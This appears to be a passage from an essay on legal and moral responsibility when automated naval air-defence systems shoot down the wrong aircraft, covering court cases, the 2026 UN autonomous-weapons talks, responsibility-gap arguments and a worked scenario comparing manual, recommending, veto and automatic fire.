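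Secrecy has also stopped claims by American sailors' families. After the attack on Stark, relatives sued General Dynamics, which made the Phalanx gun. Two appeals courts dismissed the suits, in Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics (1991) and Bareford v. General Dynamics (1992), because the families could not prove a defect without information that the Navy was entitled to keep secret. The strength of their case is therefore unknown. The gun had been in stand-by and had a wiring fault, which suggests that its design was not the only problem.

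Friendly forces face further barriers. Feres v. United States (1950) bars service members from suing the government for injuries that arise from their service, so the crew of the jet that Gettysburg destroyed could not sue it. They might try to sue the maker of the faulty software, but Boyle v. United Technologies (1988) protects a contractor from claims over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that only it knew about. This defence does not cover a product that fails to meet its specifications. Even so, in Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft (1993), a federal court dismissed a manufacturing defect suit by the families of Marines killed by an American missile in 1991, partly by applying the reasoning in Koohi.

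British law has left more room for claims about decisions made before combat. In Smith v. Ministry of Defence (2013), the UK Supreme Court let soldiers' families pursue negligence claims over equipment and training. In one group of claims, about a British tank that fired on another in Iraq in 2003, the claimants argued that the ministry should have provided target-identification equipment and better training in recognising vehicles. The court held that combat immunity did not automatically extend to such earlier decisions, but it did not decide whether the ministry had been negligent. A British pilot bringing a similar claim could focus on a ship's IFF equipment, so that a judge would not have to second-guess the captain.

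### The UN talks and ship defence

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with especially cruel or indiscriminate effects. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is non-binding and that the US and Russia prefer national guidelines to an international treaty.

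*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary by Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, sets out the agreed description of these systems. The description covers weapons and technological components that together can identify, select and engage a target, in a way that results in loss of life, without intervention by an operator. Aegis fits this wording because in automatic mode it can shoot down a crewed aircraft unless someone intervenes. An interceptor that could destroy only missiles would be harder to classify, because its targets would have no one aboard.

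An earlier draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), dealt with such cases more directly. It stated that a system still met the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system even if a person had set the target parameters, or if a navy could use it only to destroy objects in a particular case. Under the first provision, a captain could not take a weapon outside the definition by writing its firing rule himself.

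The agreed wording applies to systems based on what they can do, so it could cover equipment beyond the ship that fires. Sari argues that a networked sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because its data could contribute to an engagement. A second ship's radar might therefore need legal review as part of the weapon, even when the network only displays tracks.

A weapon that meets the description is not necessarily banned. In a paper for the September meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the others to military objectives by nature. An anti-ship missile is military by nature, so automatic missile defence could continue under both proposals. A rule that lets a ship fire at any unidentified aircraft would be much harder to defend, because some of those aircraft will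 be airliners.

Governments also disagree about how much control the text requires. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye understands that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. If other states share that reading, a captain could satisfy the text by activating a carefully written rule and supervising it.

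The talks have paid less attention to machines that only advise. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, notes that an earlier version of the text would not have covered AI systems that support targeting decisions. A person ordered the shots aboard both Vincennes and Gettysburg, so rules on weapons that fire without human intervention would have done little to prevent either mistake.

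The draft discussed in March 2026 stated that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, which Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) noted with approval. But responsibility is easier to assign when investigators can reconstruct what the system did. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final September text dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. If no one has to keep traceable records, an investigator might know that the captain is responsible in principle but be unable to establish what he did wrong.

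In November, the convention's members held their five-yearly review conference. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, though they left that option open. The ICRC called this a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had voted in a UN committee the month before for a resolution in favour of negotiations. In December 2026, therefore, no treaty specifically governed automatic fire from warships, and the existing law of armed conflict still applied.

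### Testing the claim of a legal gap

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued that fully autonomous weapons could kill people unlawfully without anyone being held to account. Suppose Vincennes had been in automatic mode and had shot down Flight 655 under a rule its captain had written.

The claim is strongest for the individual operator, because nobody would have chosen the target or pressed a key. A prosecutor could still accuse the supervising officer of neglect for failing to stop the shot, but would have to prove that he had a duty to intervene, enough time to do so and some sign of the mistake. That would be difficult with only 15 seconds to act and a wrong label on the screen. Even if the officer had fired by hand, he would probably escape a war crimes conviction because his mistake was honest, so automation mainly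 makes it harder to prove the lesser offence of neglect.

The captain would remain answerable for writing the rule, activating it and leaving it on. A court martial could ask whether he had checked the airline schedule or excluded the air lane. Written orders would be good evidence, so the charge might be easier to prove than one about a confused conversation in the operations room. But the Navy would decide whether to bring it, and in 1988 the armed forces disciplined nobody. The passengers' families would have no right to force a trial.

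Automatic fire would change the state's responsibility least, because the shot would be an act of the United States in either mode. Iran had difficulty finding a court with the power to hear its case, and automation would make that neither easier nor harder. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposed that states be liable for serious violations involving autonomous weapons even when nobody acted with criminal intent. This would make a claim easier to win on the merits, but a state could still refuse to accept a court's jurisdiction.

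Under Koohi, the companies owed the passengers no duty of care, so they would not have been liable even if Aegis had fired at the airliner automatically rather than only displaying its track. US courts have since disagreed about how far the combat exclusion protects contractors, especially when they act without the military's authorisation. A claimant who overcame the exclusion could still lose because the evidence was secret.

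A case can sometimes go ahead even when evidence about the software is secret. Under Britain's Justice and Security Act 2013, a judge in a civil case can consider secret evidence in a closed hearing, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the excluded claimant's interests. The claimant is at a serious disadvantage because they cannot see the evidence or discuss it with that lawyer. But the judge could still compare the recorded track with what the system displayed and decide whether a defect had contributed to the shot.

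## Moral arguments about control and blame

A navy can discipline a captain, and a state can pay compensation, even if nobody deserves blame for firing. Some philosophers argue that automation will make such cases common because it takes away the control and understanding that blame requires.

### The responsibility gap

The argument goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). People have usually held a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because those people could predict its behavior. Matthias argued that nobody can predict the behavior of machines that learn, so society must either stop using them, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap" in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm they cause.

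Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to weapons. He asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime. He ruled out the designers because they built the weapon to choose for itself, the commander because they could not control what it chose, and the machine because punishing it makes no sense. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires someone who can justly be held responsible for the deaths.

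Applied to a warship, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a wrongful shot only if he controlled it and understood, or should have understood, what he was doing.
2. A crew that has only seconds, or cannot tell why the system recommends a shot, lacks that control or understanding.
3. Nobody outside the operations room had enough control or understanding either.
4. So nobody deserves blame.

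Most philosophers accept something like the first premise, but they disagree about ignorance. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) sets three conditions: the person controlled the act, the act caused the outcome, and the person believed he could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. An officer who never considered that a track might be an airliner may fail the last condition and so escape blame. Kate Devitt's *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) is less lenient about ignorance. A person can deserve blame for recklessness, which is foreseeing harm and doing nothing to prevent it, or for negligence, which is not considering the probable harm at all. This is closer to how people judge a driver who pulls out without looking. On this view, a crew's honest mistake leaves a responsibility gap only if nobody could reasonably have expected the crew to know better.

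The second premise is true in that a crew with very little time cannot make some checks. But a captain usually knows when he can't check a track. He can still weigh the risk of being hit against the risk of killing harmless people, and a few seconds may be enough if he has thought about that choice beforehand. Lack of time can excuse him for not making a radio call without excusing him for treating a doubtful track as a certain enemy.

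Opaque recommendations are a smaller problem on most warships than Matthias's argument suggests, because the ships' systems follow written rules. A captain who activates the invented firing rule knows that it will engage any fast, unidentified track within 25 km, but not which aircraft will be there or whether the IFF equipment will be working. With older weapons, too, the situation could change while a shot was in the air. According to *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), people traditionally regarded the resulting deaths as terrible but not immoral, because those who fired had done their best with what they knew. But a shell is in the air for about a minute, while a firing rule may stay active all day, and the captain can foresee that a late airliner might fly past while the rule is active.

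Sparrow's claim that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death depends on what "responsible" means. If someone must deserve blame for every wrongful death, no war that includes honest mistakes can be just, even one in which sailors aim every gun by hand. If someone only has to explain each death, pay compensation and correct the fault, a captain and a state can do that for an automatic shot too, so automatic ship defence can meet the requirement.

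Sparrow later also objected that autonomous weapons fail to respect enemy combatants. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that weapons people already accept are no different in this way. The dispute has little bearing on interceptors fired at missiles, because missiles have no one aboard.

### Tracing blame to earlier choices

The third premise fails if someone made a blameworthy choice before the shot. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander in Sparrow's example, who activates an autonomous weapon that then kills the wrong person, had control because he could choose whether to activate it. The same is true of a captain who turns on automatic mode. Other people, such as the officers who drafted the rule, trained the crew or sent the ship into a busy strait, also made choices.

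However, a person who controls whether a machine starts is not necessarily to blame for what it does. A driver chooses to start the car but does not deserve blame for every accident that follows. Suppose a captain turns on automatic mode during a real attack, after excluding the air lane and testing the IFF equipment. An unknown software fault then removes a jet's friendly label, and the ship shoots it down. Tracing blame back to the captain's choice fails here because the choice was right when he made it. Tracing therefore closes the responsibility gap only where someone's earlier choice was careless.

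The Patriot shootings of 2003 are a much better case for tracing. Bode and Watts report that the US Army already knew the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but it didn't tell the crews and kept saying that a software fix was on the way. IFF had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Because the Army trusted the automatic mode, it had reduced its crews' training and experience. A 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the British Tornado. The people who withheld the warning and cut the training had months or years to think, so they are better candidates for blame than the lieutenant.

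### Sharing the blame

Tracing responsibility for a firing often leads to several people. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that spreading tasks over many people and machines makes it harder to say who is responsible. One reply is that the people involved share the blame.

A person's blame need not shrink because others share it. If a technician knew that the interrogator was failing and said nothing, and the captain ignored a call that the track was friendly, each may deserve as much blame as if the other had done nothing wrong. But involving more people does not create blame if everyone acted with reasonable care. Suppose five people check a track, and each misses one wrong label in ten despite being careful. If their misses are independent, all five will miss about one in every 100,000 wrong labels. A wrongful shot could follow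 even though none of them had been careless.

The navy can foresee mistakes that no single sailor could, because it can add up the cases. If its crews handle a million wrongly labelled tracks over the years, it should expect all five people to miss the error about ten times. It may therefore deserve blame for doing nothing about it. Some philosophers doubt that an organisation can deserve blame in the way a person can. Even if they are right, the individual officials who saw the figures and could have acted on them could still deserve blame.

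### Accepting responsibility in advance

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that a commander accept responsibility before the operation. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander would authorise what an autonomous system may do while people cannot usefully intervene, whether because events move too fast or because they move so slowly that people stop paying attention.

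The commander would first work through possible situations with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They would slow down fast engagements in simulation so that he could examine each decision. The directive would then record the permitted missions, the expected conditions and his attitude to risk, and separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the actions the commander authorises. An ordinary firing rule might give only a threshold, such as "above 200 m/s", while a directive could also record why the commander chose that speed and which faults the engineers had told him about.

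Devitt holds that a commander cannot be morally responsible for a directive if others gave him only partial information to serve their own agenda. A captain whose navy had hidden a known IFF fault from him would be in that position.

Devitt concedes that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and patients and doctors can't discuss every possibility beforehand. Combat is at least as hard to foresee. She replies that people can limit what a machine does, and that the machine will not depart from what was agreed. But that consistency is also dangerous, because a ship in automatic mode will keep firing under an outdated rule until someone turns it off, whereas a doctor may notice that a directive no longer fits the patient.

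Signing a directive also doesn't make someone blameworthy. A captain can agree to give up his command if anything goes wrong, but if the cause was a fault nobody could have known about, he still hasn't been careless. And unlike a patient, he accepts the risk largely on behalf of others, including airline passengers who never agreed to it. The directive would be more useful as evidence of what he knew and considered when he made the earlier choice.

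### What makes human control meaningful

Many critics of autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control" over each use of force. Article 36, a campaign group, introduced the phrase in 2013. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later defined it more precisely, drawing on "guidance control" from the philosophy of free will. Under their definition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

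The invented firing rule could meet the second requirement, because a captain can understand it fully. It does badly on the first, because the presence of 200 passengers is a decisive reason not to fire but does not change what the system does if the aircraft is unidentified.

Bode and Watts studied how much control people have in practice. They catalogued 28 air defence systems used by at least 60 states: 11 close-in systems, 11 area defence systems and six ballistic missile defences. For each, they recorded the automated functions, the upgrades and, where they could find them, the response time and the number of targets it could handle at once. They then examined four systems that had shot down aircraft by mistake: Aegis, Patriot, Buk and Tor-M1. A Buk destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, and a Tor-M1 destroyed Ukraine International Airlines Flight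 752 near Tehran in 2020, killing 176.

Bode and Watts conclude that successive upgrades have moved operators from active control to passive supervision. An operator may have almost nothing to do for hours and then have seconds to judge a decision he did not follow. In automatic mode, several close-in systems reportedly take about six seconds from detection to engagement. Operators may keep the formal power to decide, but Bode and Watts argue that in some situations this control has become meaningless. They add that a 1987 US law requires an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal force, but that nobody has defined the phrase. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, wrote that a "warm body" at the console could be enough to satisfy it.

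Bode and Watts's catalogue is good evidence that automation has spread, but weaker evidence that people have lost control. It relies on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and they call its entries indicative rather than definite. They usually could not find out which mode crews used or which rules of engagement applied. Response time is also an ambiguous measure of control, because a system that needs only six seconds leaves little time to intervene in automatic mode, but gives the crew more time to judge if they must approve the shot.

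The four detailed cases don't all show passive supervision. Patriot was in automatic mode, but the crew of Vincennes fired manually. Bode and Watts think the Tor-M1 probably fired manually too, and they could not establish the Buk's mode. The trend they describe therefore depends heavily on the Patriot case. Even in that case, lack of time was only part of the problem. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, well above the 15 seconds that Cummings and colleagues give for a veto, but the crew still lacked the information they needed to doubt the machine.

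Technology can also give operators that information. Bode and Watts quote the maker of the Crotale, a short-range missile system, as saying that a new infrared camera lets operators see what kind of aircraft they are tracking. This is a manufacturer's claim, but a camera could give an operator a reason to reject a wrong label, which a faster radar could not.

### When a person makes the defence worse

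In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) argues that human control is worth having only if it makes a weapon safer or more accurate. In ship self-defence, which must react faster than people can, adding a person may make the results worse. She treats this as a question for testing but gives no trial results.

Whether a person should approve each shot may depend on the mix of missiles and airliners in the air. In a hypothetical comparison, an automatic system lets one missile in 100 through and fires on one airliner in 1,000. When a person must approve each shot, one missile in 10 gets through, but the ship fires on only one airliner in 5,000.

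| Situation | Arrangement | Expected missile hits | Expected airliners fired on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by ten missiles, with one airliner nearby | Automatic | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Attack by ten missiles, with one airliner nearby | Human approval | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Ordinary day with 40 airliners and no missiles | Automatic | 0 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary day with 40 airliners and no missiles | Human approval | 0 | 0.008 |

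During the attack, requiring approval would lead to almost one extra hit on the ship while avoiding only a very small risk to the airliner. On the ordinary day, requiring approval prevents four-fifths of the wrongful shots and has no drawback. Davidovic's argument therefore supports using automatic mode for short periods under attack, but not leaving it on beside a busy air lane.

She also warns that oversight can be an illusion even when there is enough time. Engineers test a weapon together with its operators and change the display until the operators make the right choices. Suppose operators in a test wrongly reject good recommendations whenever something resembling a school bus appears on the screen. If the engineers remove that detail, accuracy improves, but partly because operators have less reason to disagree. Good design involves removing distractions, so the change isn't necessarily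 wrong, but the detail may one day be the only clue that the machine has made a mistake.

Davidovic sees no moral difference between choosing one target and defining a class of targets if the information is equally good in both cases. That seems right, but someone who writes a firing rule in the morning rarely knows as much about an aircraft that arrives in the afternoon as someone who decides whether to fire when it arrives.

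### Moral buffers and moral crumple zones

Automation may also change how responsible people feel. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies how people supervise machines, described a "moral buffer" in which people who act through a computer may feel distant from the result and see the machine as partly responsible. She drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which fewer people kept giving what they believed were electric shocks when the victim was closer to them.

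Physical distance alone cannot explain much of a change aboard ship, because the sailors who plotted aircraft by hand in 1948 did not see their targets either. Automation might add a different kind of distance if an officer thinks of himself as approving the computer's decision. Douer and Meyer's students felt that they contributed less when they had a better aid, but their measured share of the decision was also smaller, so they may have been right. To test for a moral buffer, researchers would have to compare people who contributed equally and see whether those using a machine felt less responsible.

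The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Devitt calls such an operator "cooked", meaning a capable soldier who is not responsible because a reduced role has taken away his awareness and power to act. An operator could feel little responsibility before an accident and still receive most of the blame afterwards.

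After Iran shot down Flight 752, an Iranian general said that any mistake was by "one of our members". But the operator had repeatedly heard that cruise missiles were coming, had about ten seconds to interpret his radar and could not reach his superiors for permission to fire. Blaming him alone ignored the people responsible for those conditions. He may still deserve some of the blame, because the aircraft's speed, height and position in a civil corridor all pointed to an airliner.

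### One captain and four systems

Suppose an airliner running behind schedule flies towards a warship at 230 m/s. The crew detects it at 80 km, but the ship's IFF interrogator has failed. A technician suspected the fault and told nobody. A 30-second radio call to air traffic control would identify the flight. The captain wants to stop any attacker 20 km away with the 900 m/s interceptor from the earlier example, so the ship must fire by the time the aircraft is about 25 km away. The airliner reaches that range 239 s after detection.

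The same captain faces this situation with four systems, and each time the ship destroys the airliner:

- With hand plotting, the crew takes 220 s to plot the track and prepare the weapon. The captain has 19 s left and orders the shot.
- With a system that recommends, this takes 60 s, which leaves 179 s. The captain approves the shot after 20 s without making the call.
- With a veto, the system announces that it will fire in 15 s. The captain lets the time run out.
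- In automatic mode, the system fires before the captain has looked at the track.

In the last two versions, the captain activated the invented firing rule that morning, when no attack was under way, and did not exclude the air lane.

| System | Who is to blame if control at the moment of firing decides | Who is to blame if earlier choices count | What accepting responsibility in advance adds |
|---|---|---|---|
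| Hand plotting | The captain, if he could safely have waited | Also anyone who carelessly left the ship without current flight information | Nothing, unless a directive covers manual fire |
| Recommendation | The captain | The captain, mainly for his choice at the time | Nothing, unless a directive covers approved shots |
| Veto | The captain, if he could safely have stopped the shot and checked | The captain, for activating the rule beside an air lane | The captain answers for the shot, and the directive shows whether he considered airliners |
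| Automatic | Nobody | The captain, for activating the rule beside an air lane | The captain answers for the shot, and the directive shows whether he considered airliners |

If people can share blame, the technician deserves some in all four versions, because he made the same mistake each time. Bode and Watts's argument would also draw attention to whoever designed the veto and automatic arrangements, which gave the captain little chance to question the label. By Davidovic's test, the captain chose badly in both arrangements, because automatic fire had no advantage when there was no attack.

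The first column is less clear than the times suggest, because the captain chose the 20 km limit himself. With hand plotting, he could have made the call and still stopped an attacker about 18 km away. With the veto, he could have spent 5 s stopping the shot and 30 s making the call, and still stopped an attacker about 16 km away. If he had good reason to think an enemy would release a missile at 20 km, refusing to wait may have been reasonable. If 20 km was only a comfortable margin, he had more control than the 19 or 15 seconds imply.

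As in law, a captain with more time to decide must do more to meet the same standard of care. The captain with the recommending system had 159 s left when he approved the shot, enough for five calls. Both captains made the same mistake, but he deserves more blame than the captain with 19 s left because he had a much better chance to avoid it.

Having time before firing makes a captain more to blame only if he could have known he had it and had something useful to do with it. Gettysburg's watch team believed missiles were approaching, so it would be unfair to judge them as if they knew they could wait, though someone could still blame them for forming that belief carelessly. A captain with three minutes but no radio or other source of evidence may have no way to check further.

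A captain might prefer automatic mode because nobody could accuse him of failing to use time he didn't have. Tracing blame back to his choice of mode removes most of that advantage. If he had no military need for automatic mode, he was careless to give up the time to check.
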